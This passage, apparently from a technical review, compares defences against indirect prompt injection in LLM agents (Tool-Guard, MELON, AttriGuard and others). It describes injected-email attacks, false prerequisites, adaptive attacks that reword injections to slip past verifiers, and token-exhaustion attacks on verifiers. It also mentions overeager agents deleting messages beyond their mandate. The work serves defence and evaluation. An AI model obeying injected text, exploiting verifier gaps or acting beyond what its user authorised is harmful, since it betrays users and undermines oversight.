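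The paper defines the method this way, but the planning prompt in its appendix gives the model both lists at once, with an instruction to choose from one of them. If the experiments used that prompt, the model could still see the tampered description, and the separation depended on the model following that instruction.

Shi and colleagues tampered with the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo, choosing ones that agents rarely use. With GPT-4o, Tool-Guard reduced attack success from 43.3% to 2.1% (2 of 97 tasks) and benign utility from 76.3% to 72.2%. With four other models, at most 1% of attacks succeeded. These attacks were static, but the researchers also ran adaptive ones. Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long.

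Other defences did worse. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against a filter that removes irrelevant tools, 19.6% against Progent, and 24.7% against DRIFT, which updates its security rules as the agent works. The comparison is a little unfair to Progent and DRIFT, because Shi and colleagues wrote extra text to mislead the policy generators in those two.

As with VIGIL, the checks provide most of the security and the replanning preserves the agent's usefulness. With the checks alone, attack success stayed at 2.1%, but benign utility fell to 55.7%.

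Tool-Guard's suspicion check would not catch the false account number in the email example. Under its instructions, an ID, amount or recipient is not suspicious if it appears in an earlier tool result, and the attacker's number does because the assistant read it in an email. The rule makes sense against tampered descriptions, since a value that appears only in a description fails the check. An application that also reads strangers' emails needs another check for values that come from those emails.

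### Vague tasks

The contribution test works best when the user asks for something specific. Chang and colleagues describe an unpaid invoice containing an instruction to pay it. Paying it contributes nothing if the user asked for a summary, but if the user said "deal with this invoice", they may have wanted to pay it or may have wanted to dispute it.

Task Shield has the model infer missing details from the conversation. When a user says "share the project budget with stakeholders" without naming a file, a search of recent files counts as a reasonable attempt and gets a medium score, so it runs. Tool-Guard's alignment check accepts a tool unless it is completely unrelated to the task. Shi and colleagues reversed the default answers of both checks with GPT-4o-mini and report that attack success stayed near zero, so the lenient default doesn't seem to explain their results. VIGIL writes its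 constraints from the query alone, before the agent has read anything. A vague query gives it little information for writing them, and it can't revise them later.

When a task is vague, an action can also contribute to it without the user having permitted it, as when an agent told to "sort out my inbox" deletes 4,000 old messages. Auto mode tests for permission, so it would block the force-push even if that helped with the clean-up. The contribution test can stop an overeager agent from adding a new goal. For example, Jia and colleagues count it as misaligned when an assistant asked to summarise an article offers to post the summary on social media. The test is much weaker when the agent pursues the right goal by excessive means, and there are no reported results on overeager actions for any of the three frameworks.

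### Steps the user never named

Users rarely list every step a task requires. Someone who asks for a meeting room doesn't mention checking which rooms are free. Task Shield gives such a check a high score as an intermediate step, and Tool-Guard explicitly accepts tools that gather information for a later action. VIGIL's intent anchor includes the steps the user left out in its outline at the start.

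Attackers often disguise their requests as necessary steps. In Jia and colleagues' main illustration, a hostile web page states that the agent must send Alice a link before it can do the user's task. Task Shield stopped nearly all of the AgentDojo attacks that posed as important messages, so a claim of necessity alone is evidently seldom enough to get a request past the scoring model. Only 1.1% of dependency traps, which present false prerequisites, succeeded against VIGIL.

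A plausible prerequisite is harder to judge. Some banks do require an identity check before a transfer, and Shi and colleagues point out that many tool descriptions refer to other tools for good reasons. The verifier can't tell from the user's request whether a particular identity check is genuine. The developer could list the real prerequisites of each sensitive tool in advance, so that the verifier doesn't have to rely on the tool provider's claims.

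A verifier can also mistake a legitimate request for an attack. One of the harmless tasks that failed under Tool-Guard with GPT-4o was to summarise an article Bob had posted and send it to Alice. Shi and colleagues think the verifier confused this with the attacker's goal of posting all messages to a leak channel.

### When the user says to follow a document

Sometimes the user wants the agent to take instructions from a tool result. Jia and colleagues give the example "Complete my to-do list tasks". The list's items are to pay the electricity bill and buy groceries, and Task Shield should allow both, because completing the list is the user's goal. But if an attacker adds a third item, such as a transfer to a stranger, that item contributes to completing the list just as much as the other two.

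Task Shield instructs the model to be cautious with directives from tools, which may be untrustworthy even if the user mentioned them, but it doesn't explain how to distinguish the third item from the first two. Tool-Guard's suspicion check would probably accept the stranger's account number because it appears on the list. VIGIL, by contrast, is too strict. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed constraints may not suit tasks whose sub-goals emerge from retrieved data. If its sanitiser applied its deletion rules for tool descriptions to a to-do list, it would delete the items.

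AgentDojo provides little evidence on this problem. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads, so a defence can score well there by holding the agent to its first plan. Their own benchmark has 60 tasks, all of which require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in first. Of the ten defences they tested, almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL and DRIFT, which plan from the user's request as VIGIL does, lost much of their utility. Filters that look for injected instructions reduced utility to nearly zero in some cases, because they couldn't tell helpful instructions from hostile ones.

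Delegation of this kind is a normal part of using agents. Many agents now load skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of job. *Skill-Inject* (2026) points out that defences built to separate instructions from data don't apply to skills, because a skill file consists of instructions and the verifier has to find the bad ones among them.

A user can try to set limits, for example by telling the agent to follow a guide but never delete anything. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tested something similar on a defence that marks untrusted text inside the model. Attacks still succeeded only when the model had been explicitly told to follow the marked text. When it was also told not to give a specific output that the text's procedure would produce, it behaved inconsistently, splitting four to two across six nearly identical prompts. A separate verifier could enforce such a limit more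 reliably by blocking every deletion, including any the guide calls for.

Knowing who wrote each instruction also helps. If only the user can edit the to-do list, following it adds little risk. If colleagues can add items, the software could let the agent act on the user's own items and ask about the rest. This approach applies Zhang and colleagues' idea of authority and requires a record of authorship that an attacker can't alter. It doesn't help with a document that has a single outside author, such as a supplier's installation guide. The user then has to either trust the whole guide or decide beforehand what the agent may do while following it.

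## Re-running the agent to find what caused a request

Task Shield, VIGIL and Tool-Guard have a model decide whether a request makes sense for the user's task, so an attacker who supplies a plausible reason can sometimes get a harmful request past them. He et al. propose running the agent again under changed conditions to test what made it write the request.

### Why a good explanation proves little

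Language models readily produce reasons for wrong actions. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on 20 demonstrably wrong actions. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified 16 of them, and a Gemini model did so for 19. The sample is small, the two named models are old, and no attacker was involved.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which convinces a reader, from a faithful one, which identifies what caused the decision. A verifier that reads only the agent's explanation can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is faithful.

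Reading the whole transcript has a similar problem. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs, the best method identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. In the paper's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issued the refund only carried out a decision from the step before, though it looks like the cause. To find the cause, a developer has to change a step, run the agent again from there, and see whether the outcome changes.

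Before a request takes effect, a verifier can re-run the agent to find what caused it. The agent's context contains the user's task and the tool results, so the second run can change either of them.

### MELON hides the user's task

A hijacked agent's next action depends little on what the user asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, use this to detect attacks. Their defence, also called MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's task. If the same request still appears, the tool results alone were enough to produce it, and MELON treats it as an attack. At each step:

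1. The software replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." It drops the agent's earlier actions and joins all the tool results into one text.
2. The agent's model reads this text and may write tool requests. The software stores these in a cache without running them.
3. An embedding model compares each request from the real run with every request in the cache. A similarity above 0.8 counts as an attack.

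The cache is needed because the real agent may do some of the user's work before the attacker's. The masked run has none of the user's work to do, so it often makes the harmful request several steps earlier.

MELON compares only the tool requests. For an email, it compares only the recipient. When Zhu and colleagues also compared the agent's prose, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the agent could make the same harmful call in both runs but describe it differently.

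MELON's evaluation used the 629 attack cases in the original AgentDojo of Debenedetti and colleagues. With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate over four kinds of attack from 16.1% to 0.2%, but it also reduced benign utility from 80.4% to 68.0%. Under the strongest attack, the agent completed 32.9% of the users' tasks with MELON, compared with 54.1% without a defence. MELON ends the whole run when it finds a match, which stops the user's task as well as the attacker's. *MetaPI* (2026) describes the same response in its own tests. The second run also roughly doubles the API cost, though it adds little delay if both runs proceed in parallel.

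MELON wrongly stopped 9 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and in all nine the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the attacker only needed the agent to produce text, such as a recommendation of an expensive purchase. In ten, the real run reused information it already had while the masked run fetched it again, so the requests didn't match.

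The paper also gives a bound on the miss rate for a version that averages the similarity over $n$ masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt. If attacks have an average similarity $\mu$ above the threshold $\theta$, the miss rate is at most $e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$. With $\mu = 0.7$, $\theta = 0.5$ and 100 runs, the bound is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.034% (the paper gives 0.018%). The bound requires the runs to err independently, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same attack every time. It also doesn't hold for attacks with an average similarity below the threshold, where more runs make a miss more certain. Few developers would pay for 100 extra runs at every step.

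MELON's results also varied between studies. With Llama 3.3 70B, Zhu and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 1.3%, while He and colleagues measured 10.5%. The studies used different sets of attacks, and the undefended agent gave quite different results on the attacks they shared, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from MELON.

### AttriGuard weakens the tool results

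AttriGuard, a defence proposed by He and colleagues, keeps the user's task when it re-runs the agent. It rewrites the tool results so that they still supply facts but have less power to steer the agent. If a request disappears in the second run, the steering probably caused it, and AttriGuard blocks it.

MELON therefore tests whether the tool results are sufficient to produce a request, and AttriGuard tests whether their steering is necessary for it. *AgentSentry* (2026) combines the two ideas. It masks the user's request and cleans the tool results in replays that do not run the proposed calls.

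He and colleagues define what they would ideally measure. As before, $H_t$ is the agent's context at step $t$. Let $H_t^{(0)}$ be the same context with all the steering removed from the tool results and the facts left in. Let $p_t(c)$ be the probability that the agent makes tool request $c$ given $H_t$, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ the probability given $H_t^{(0)}$. The control effect of the tool results on $c$ is

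$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c).$$

Here is how this might look for the email assistant, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Request | Probability with the original messages | Probability without steering | Control effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply to the first message | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Open the salary file | 0.60 | 0.003 | 5.3 |

The steering barely affects the draft, but it makes the request to open the file 200 times as likely.

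He and colleagues use one reference context for all the requests in a step, because building a separate one for each request would mean deleting the text that made that request likely. Finding that text requires already knowing what caused the request. The shared context should reduce what they call control potency, $\mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_t^{(0)})$, where $P_t$ and $P_t^{(0)}$ are the agent's probability distributions over sets of tool requests in the two contexts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another.

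A developer who uses the agent's model through a closed API can't compute the control effect, because the API doesn't return these probabilities. The developer could estimate them by sampling, but a request with a probability of 0.003 would turn up only about three times in 1,000 runs, and the verifier would have to repeat this at every step. Also, no known method removes all the steering from a text and keeps all the facts. AttriGuard approximates the comparison by rewriting the tool results, replaying the step once and checking whether an equivalent request appears.

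*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) computes a similar difference of log-probabilities on a smaller open model that stands in for the agent's. It removes the user's request or one tool result at a time and measures how much less likely the agent's action becomes. If a tool result affects the action more than the user's request does, CausalArmor cleans that result and has the agent choose again. This takes less compute than querying a large model repeatedly, but it relies on both models responding to the same text in much the same way.

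### Replaying one step

AttriGuard handles each step of the agent's loop as follows:

1. The agent reads its ordinary context and proposes its tool requests. If it proposes none, its answer goes to the user unchecked.
2. A helper model, GPT-4.1-mini in the main tests, rewrites the newest tool results. The software keeps the rewritten versions for later steps.
3. The software builds a second context from the user's task, the agent's actual past actions and the rewritten tool results.
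4. The agent's model reads this context and proposes requests, which the software doesn't run.
5. The software compares each real request with the replayed ones. It runs those that survive and returns an empty result with a warning for the rest.

The past actions stay fixed because the second run would otherwise diverge from the first. The agent might open the messages in a different order, for example, and a few steps later the two runs would differ for reasons unrelated to an attack.

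Keeping the agent's past actions unchanged in the replay may also preserve the attack's influence. Kim and colleagues argue that a hijacked agent's earlier reasoning can lead it to repeat the attack even after the injected text is removed, so CausalArmor replaces that reasoning with a placeholder. In AttriGuard, the past actions can include the agent's prose, so if the agent had already written "I must now send the salary file to the auditors", the replay would contain that sentence.

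The helper model has three ways of rewriting a tool result:

- Structural flattening turns code-like structures into sentences. A data record with an amount and a recipient becomes "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X."
- Perspective rewriting turns commands into descriptions. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
- Causal weakening removes claims that one thing requires another. A statement that the task requires a payment to A becomes a statement that the text claims the payment is relevant.

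Level 1 uses only flattening, level 2 adds perspective rewriting, and level 3 adds causal weakening. The main tests use level 2, so the headline results don't involve causal weakening.

In step 5, AttriGuard compares the real request with those in the replay. If none has the same function name, AttriGuard blocks the real request. If the function and arguments both match, apart from formatting, the request runs. If only the function matches, a model decides after reading the user's task, the real request and the replayed versions, but not the tool results. The model is instructed to treat anything the replay did as safe, to accept a sensible alternative, and to block a changed target such as a different recipient.

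A harmless request can fail the first part just because the agent put it off until later in the replay. To make this less likely, AttriGuard tells the agent in both runs to make all independent requests in the same step.

### The email assistant under both tests

After reading the five messages, the assistant asks to save a draft reply to the first message and to open the salary file. In AttriGuard's replay, the fifth message only reports that an audit procedure calls for sending the file to an address. The assistant probably still saves a draft but doesn't ask to open the file. The original request to open the file then has no match in the replay, so AttriGuard blocks it. The two drafts will probably differ in wording, but the judging model should accept them as equivalent.

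In MELON's masked run, a neutral prompt directs the assistant to carry out any instructions it finds. The assistant will probably ask to open the salary file. That would match its request in the real run, so MELON would end the run before the user gets any more replies.

The two defences should differ more on other requests. These outcomes are what their designs suggest, and nobody has tested them on this example:

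| Request | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Open the salary file, as the fifth message orders | Blocks | Blocks |
| Reply to a customer whose message asks for a reply | May block | Allows |
| Copy replies to an outsider, because a message says to do so whenever drafting a reply | May allow | Probably blocks |
| Put the attacker's account number in a draft, after a false notice that it has changed | Allows | Probably allows |
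| Delete old messages to tidy the inbox, with no attacker involved | Allows | Probably allows |

MELON may mistake ordinary work for an attack, because a customer's request for a reply can lead the assistant to take the same action as the user's own request. It may also miss the instruction to copy replies, which takes effect only when the assistant is drafting replies, because the masked run has no reason to draft any.

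The false account number is presented as a fact, and AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so the replay will probably put the same number in the draft. The deletion gets through because an overeager agent with the same task and history will probably repeat it in the replay, and the judging model's instructions then define it as safe. Neither defence can replace a check on what the user authorised.

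### Results on AgentDojo

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four agent models and four static attacks. They excluded 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases because the attacker's goal needed only text or the user had handed the decision to untrusted content, leaving 92 tasks and 882 attack cases. If all 62 excluded attacks had succeeded and all the others had failed, the attack success rate would have been 6.6%.

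The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attack success is the average over the four attacks, and the time per task comes from runs under one of them.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11.5 s |
| PromptArmor | 54.4% | 0.5% | 21.1 s |
| MELON | 54.4% | 0.3% | 16.6 s |
| IPIGuard | 73.9% | 3.4% | 102.9 s |
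| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0.0% | 165.5 s |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0.0% | 32.4 s |

AttriGuard and CaMeL were the only defences here that stopped every attack. CaMeL plans before the agent reads any outside data, so text read later can't change the plan. This gives firmer protection than a replay, and He and colleagues acknowledge that AttriGuard isn't provably secure. But a plan made without seeing the data often fails. The agent completed 35 of the 92 tasks with CaMeL and 62 with AttriGuard, and AttriGuard was about five times as fast. With Llama 3.3 70B, the agent completed 55 tasks with no defence, 34 with CaMeL and 50 with AttriGuard.

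PromptArmor, which uses a model to delete injected instructions, let through only 0.5% of the static attacks and took less time than AttriGuard, so a developer has little reason to prefer AttriGuard based on static tests alone. AttriGuard resists adaptive attacks much better than MELON does, though some still succeed.

AttriGuard made the agent take roughly three times as long. The time rose from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama. Its effect on token use is harder to judge. Llama used about twice as many input tokens with AttriGuard as without it, but Gemini used only 7% more, because the undefended Gemini agent had wasted tokens on the attacker's tasks. These counts leave out the helper model. When there are no attacks, a developer should expect AttriGuard to at least double token use.

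AttriGuard did much worse on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. With GPT-4.1-mini, it reduced the average attack success rate from 87.9% to 40.4%. He et al. explain that many of the benchmark's users ask for the sensitive action themselves, and the benchmark counts any such action as a successful attack. These cases may account for most of the remaining successes, but the paper doesn't report a rate without them.

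### How a defence can raise utility

With Gemini, the agent completed nine more ordinary tasks with AttriGuard than without it. A verifier can only block requests, so this increase needs an explanation. He et al. explain similar increases for two other defences, but not for AttriGuard.

Two defences helped agents complete more tasks by correcting faults unrelated to security. Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the current time, which ended the task. IPIGuard prevents many of these stops by setting the order of the agent's tool calls in advance. The ordinary Llama model completed 59.8% of tasks, while a version trained to resist injections completed 78.3%. The ordinary model often made small syntax errors in its tool calls, such as a missing bracket, and the training largely fixed them.

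Extra wording in the prompt can help too. Zhu and colleagues found that repeating the user's prompt raised GPT-4o's benign utility from 80.4% to 83.5%, probably by keeping the model focused on the task. AttriGuard also changes the real run by instructing the agent to make independent requests together and by adding a warning after a block. Giving the undefended agent the same instruction would show how much of the gain comes from the instruction.

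Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested AttriGuard independently in *Influence Is Not Authority*, running 14 tasks five times each. When there was no attack, the agent did worse with AttriGuard, succeeding in 39 of 70 runs compared with 46 of 70 with no defense. With so few tasks, the difference could be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that AttriGuard improves an agent's work.

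### What each part contributes

He and colleagues also changed one part of AttriGuard at a time, using GPT-4.1-mini and an attack that tells the agent which tools to use.

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default, level 2 rewriting | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| Level 1 rewriting | 76.5% | 12.2% |
| Level 3 rewriting | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| Exact matching, no judging model | 64.7% | 0.0% |
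| No instruction to group requests | 67.6% | 0.4% |
| Agent acts on rewritten text, no replay | 61.8% | 0.0% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 34 tasks and 230 attacks, so one task changes the first column by about three points. Exact matching reduced the number of completed tasks by only two. A drop makes sense because two harmless drafts rarely have identical wording, but its size is uncertain.

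The rise to 12.2% corresponds to 28 attacks and is much more reliable. Flattening code-like structures doesn't sufficiently weaken an attack written in ordinary prose. In the last row, the rewriting stopped every attack even without a replay. The replay mainly improves usefulness, because the agent can act on the original text, with every name and number intact, while only the check depends on the rewritten version.

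In perspective rewriting, the helper model is also instructed to delete any passage presented as a message to the AI assistant. The two strongest static attacks both open as an important message from the user to the model, so this rule could remove them entirely. The 0% result may therefore come partly from recognising familiar wording, which is the weakness He and colleagues criticise in other defences. Rerunning the tests without the deletion rule would show whether it does.

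### Long tasks and unstable agents

AttriGuard reduced utility most with Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo's travel tasks, by roughly 20%. Some of these tasks need up to 18 tool calls, and Llama's requests differed more between the real run and the replay than the stronger models' requests did.

If each harmless request had an independent 2% chance of disappearing in the replay, a task with 18 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one wrongful block. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged request instead of blocking it. That would let some of these tasks finish, but users would see more permission prompts.

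### Goals that fit the user's task

AttriGuard can't detect an attack that works without steering the agent. In all the successful attacks on it that He and colleagues examined, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a certain website, and the injected text could be reduced to a hint that more information was available there. An agent gathering information may follow such a hint on its own initiative, and the agents did so in the replay too.

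Attacks are more likely to succeed when the user leaves more decisions to the agent. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that on banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user's request was most open-ended and 13.9% of the time when it was fully specified.

Ordinary requests also depend on outside text, which makes them look like attacks. Ahad and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so a tool result influences the payment, but the user still chose Alice. They built 24 sets of matched cases that kept the action the same within each set but took a needed value from either the user or a legitimate tool. On a reconstruction of CausalArmor's score, taking the value from the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 sets. On average,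 this change affected the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. Any threshold that cleared every harmless case caught at most 18 of 48 unauthorised actions.

In the matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised requests and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be chance, even though its rewriting keeps the facts that CausalArmor's test removes, which should help. In 138 of 240 checks on unauthorised requests, the replay produced an identical request, so the request ran without reaching the judging model. Ahad and colleagues designed these cases to be difficult and supplied the unauthorised requests themselves, so the figures don't predict ordinary performance. In live runs with a conflicting instruction in the tool results, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 runs to 2.

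After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised request, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases, but it did so in none of the nine cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorised request.

Ahad and colleagues also found a fault in the version of AttriGuard they tested. When the defence's own intervention left every tool result in a step empty, the software skipped the check on the next step's requests. Of 168 sensitive calls in the defended runs, 18 ran unchecked for this reason, and two of those produced the unauthorised outcome. That outcome occurred in only two defended runs, so the fault probably accounts for both. A local patch restored the check. Developers can test for this kind of fault by making the verifier block every request in one step and confirming that it still checks the requests in the next.

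## Testing verifiers against attacks adapted to them

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, MELON let through 0.3% of static attacks and AttriGuard let through none. Those attacks were written without regard to either defence. An attacker can read the papers, send a message to a test account, see what the verifier blocks and rewrite the message. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to eight defences, with full access to the models, and succeeded against each in more than half of 100 cases. The agents ran on two small models, and the study didn't measure how the defences affected ordinary work.

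*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve defences. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and human attackers reached 100%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

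### Knowledge, feedback and budget

Researchers call very different tests adaptive. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) separates two meanings of the word. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and uses that knowledge to write attacks. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries an attack on the running system, observes what happens and revises it. A test can include either ability or both, so readers can't tell from the word "adaptive" alone which abilities the attacker had.

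The attacker in *AutoDojo* revises attacks after seeing the results, but knows only the general kinds of defence described in public research, not which defence is running or whether there is one. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its model's weights, and gets up to ten rounds of feedback, which can include the defence's own explanations. Zhan and colleagues' attackers also had the weights, which let them calculate which changes to a text would help the attack. Someone attacking a closed commercial model can't do that directly, but a team that uses an open-weight model as its verifier should assume that attackers have a copy.

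A developer should also assume that attackers know how the verifier works. Anthropic and OpenAI have published much of their verifiers' design, and anyone can buy the product and practise attacks on their own account, where the victim can't see the failed attempts.

A real attack is harder than a rehearsed one because the attacker usually doesn't know what the victim will ask the agent to do. *AutoDojo* reflects this by requiring one planted text to work across many user requests. In the AttriGuard tests, the attacker knew the user's exact task and could watch the agent's inputs and outputs. The AttriGuard paper calls such an attacker unlikely in practice and uses the test to stress the defence, so the resulting success rates don't predict how often real users would be harmed.

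The number of attempts an attacker gets can greatly change the measured success rate. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (Anthropic's safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. When the agent worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

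Results from one attempt don't reliably predict results from many. Suppose a single attempt on case $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, and attempts are independent. The expected share of $N$ cases broken within $k$ attempts is

$$S_k = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k.$$

Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which attack success was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at one hundred. If every case had the same independent 4.7% chance on each attempt, success would reach 38% at ten attempts and 99% at one hundred. The measured curve is much flatter, probably because some cases are much harder to attack than others. Testers should therefore report the whole curve, or at least several points on it.

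Readers also need to know whether an attack success rate is measured per attempt or per case, where a case may allow several attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%. Comparing one model's single-attempt rate with another's 15-attempt rate would be of little use to a buyer.

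### Attacking the agent and the verifier together

An injected message has to persuade the agent to make a harmful request, and that request then has to get past the verifier. Wording that makes one of these steps more likely to succeed can make the other less likely to. Testers therefore have to optimise the attack for both steps at once, or the verifier may seem strong only because the attack was weak.

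Narisetty and colleagues ran into this problem when testing Progent, in which a language model writes rules for tool calls and ordinary code enforces them. They tested it in AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the author of the rules. A static attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, averaged over three kinds of application. An attack they wrote by hand to mislead the rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They suggest that its wording, softened to get past the rule-writing model, was also less persuasive to the agent.

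An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the static attack, so adapting should never lower the success rate. On Slack tasks, however, the static attack succeeded against Progent 10.8% of the time and the adapted one 4.2%. On banking tasks, the static attack succeeded 1.9% of the time and the adapted one 3.7%. An attacker who picked the better attack for each application would average about 4.8%. Testers can account for this by counting a case as broken if any attack in the set succeeds, including the static ones.

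Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which sells security tools built on the same principle as Progent, and their paper isn't peer-reviewed. They acknowledge that their attack is weak and that a stronger one might still succeed.

Shi and colleagues had similar trouble when they tested Tool-Guard against attackers who knew its details. They ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. As in their main tests, the attackers tampered with tool descriptions.

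| Attack | Successes without Tool-Guard | Successes with Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original, static | 10 | 0 |
| Three versions rewritten by hand to pass the checks | 9, 9 and 6 | 0 |
| Automated search, PAIR | 15 | 2 |
| Automated search, TAP | 13 | 0 |

The handwritten versions were weaker than the original attack even with no defence, so their zero success rates are little evidence that Tool-Guard works. The automated attacks are a better test, and Tool-Guard stopped most of them. Neither of its checks reads the tool descriptions, which helps because the attacker can't use the descriptions to address the checks directly.

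The numbers are small, though, because GPT-4o-mini resisted most of the attacks without a defence. Shi and colleagues found that most of the other models they tested, including GPT-4o, were easier to mislead, so using any of those would have been a harder test of Tool-Guard. The attacker also controlled only tool descriptions. An attacker who could also write tool results would have a way to reach the suspicion check.

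An attacker can also try to stall a verifier instead of fooling it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) made LLM verifiers generate 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. They found that developers who cap the tokens must choose between letting unchecked requests run and blocking legitimate work.

### AttriGuard after 200 attempts

He et al. compared AttriGuard with three other defences on 61 cases drawn at random from AgentDojo. The attacker was an automated search based on the methods of Nasr et al. It received a description of the defence and, after each attempt, feedback on which calls the defence had blocked. It had 200 attempts per case, which He et al. later raised to 500.

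The table gives the number of cases broken with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. PIGuard is a trained classifier that scans tool results. The last column comes from the separate test on 92 ordinary tasks.

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive, 200 attempts | Adaptive, 500 attempts | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 3 of 61 (4.9%) | 32 (52.5%) | 35 (57.4%) | 34.8% |
| PromptArmor | 0 | 18 (29.5%) | 19 (31.1%) | 54.4% |
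| MELON | 0 | 50 (82.0%) | 55 (90.2%) | 54.4% |
| AttriGuard | 0 | 4 (6.6%) | 4 (6.6%) | 67.4% |

Of the other three defences, MELON had the lowest attack success in the full static test but the highest under adaptive attack. This may be because MELON can miss attacks that work only when the agent is also carrying out the user's task.

Attacks succeeded against AttriGuard in 4 of 61 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 16%. The interval for PromptArmor, the next best, is about 20% to 42%, so AttriGuard's lead on these cases is probably not luck. The agent's own resistance can't explain the lead either. Attacks succeeded against MELON in 50 cases, and MELON can stop a hijacked agent but can't cause a hijacking, so the attacker must have been able to hijack the Gemini agent in at least 50 of the 61 cases.

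The result with Llama 3.3 70B is less clear. The attacker broke AttriGuard in 6 cases, PromptArmor in 25 and PIGuard in 34. It broke Meta-SecAlign, a version of the Llama model trained to resist injections, in 15. If AttriGuard and Meta-SecAlign were equally good, a gap this large between them would still appear roughly one time in twenty. Meta-SecAlign also completed 78.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.3% for AttriGuard on the Llama model without that training. Given these figures, some developers would reasonably prefer Meta-SecAlign. The two could also work together, since Meta-SecAlign changes the agent's model and AttriGuard checks its requests, but He and colleagues don't report testing the combination.

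#### What the four successes have in common

Raising the budget from 200 to 500 attempts let attacks succeed against MELON in five more cases and against AttriGuard in no additional cases. The few successful attacks on AttriGuard took a median of only 6.5 attempts. That median leaves out the cases where the attack failed, so it doesn't mean that AttriGuard is easy to break in general.

Every successful attack on AttriGuard had the goal described earlier, a visit to one particular website. The attacker succeeded six times with Llama, so if both models faced the same sample, at least six of the 61 cases must have had this goal. He et al. don't give the exact number.

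The overall rate of 6.6% may therefore combine a high failure rate on one goal with no failures on any other. The rate would have been higher if the sample had included more goals of this kind, and might have been zero without any. Real attackers choose their own goals and would presumably favour the ones that get through. Developers should group the results by the attacker's goal and focus most on goals that could look like part of the user's task.

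#### Reasons for caution

He and colleagues tested their own method, AttriGuard. They gave the attacker the same budget against each defence, and they report that it also tried to manipulate AttriGuard's rewriting and judging models, without success. This was a serious attempt to break the system, but no human attackers took part, and people who want to break a defence may find approaches that its designers didn't think of.

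The comparison also leaves out CaMeL, which is odd because CaMeL had stopped every static attack and He et al. say they picked the three defences that did best against those attacks. It therefore doesn't show whether AttriGuard holds up as well as a defence that plans before reading any untrusted data.

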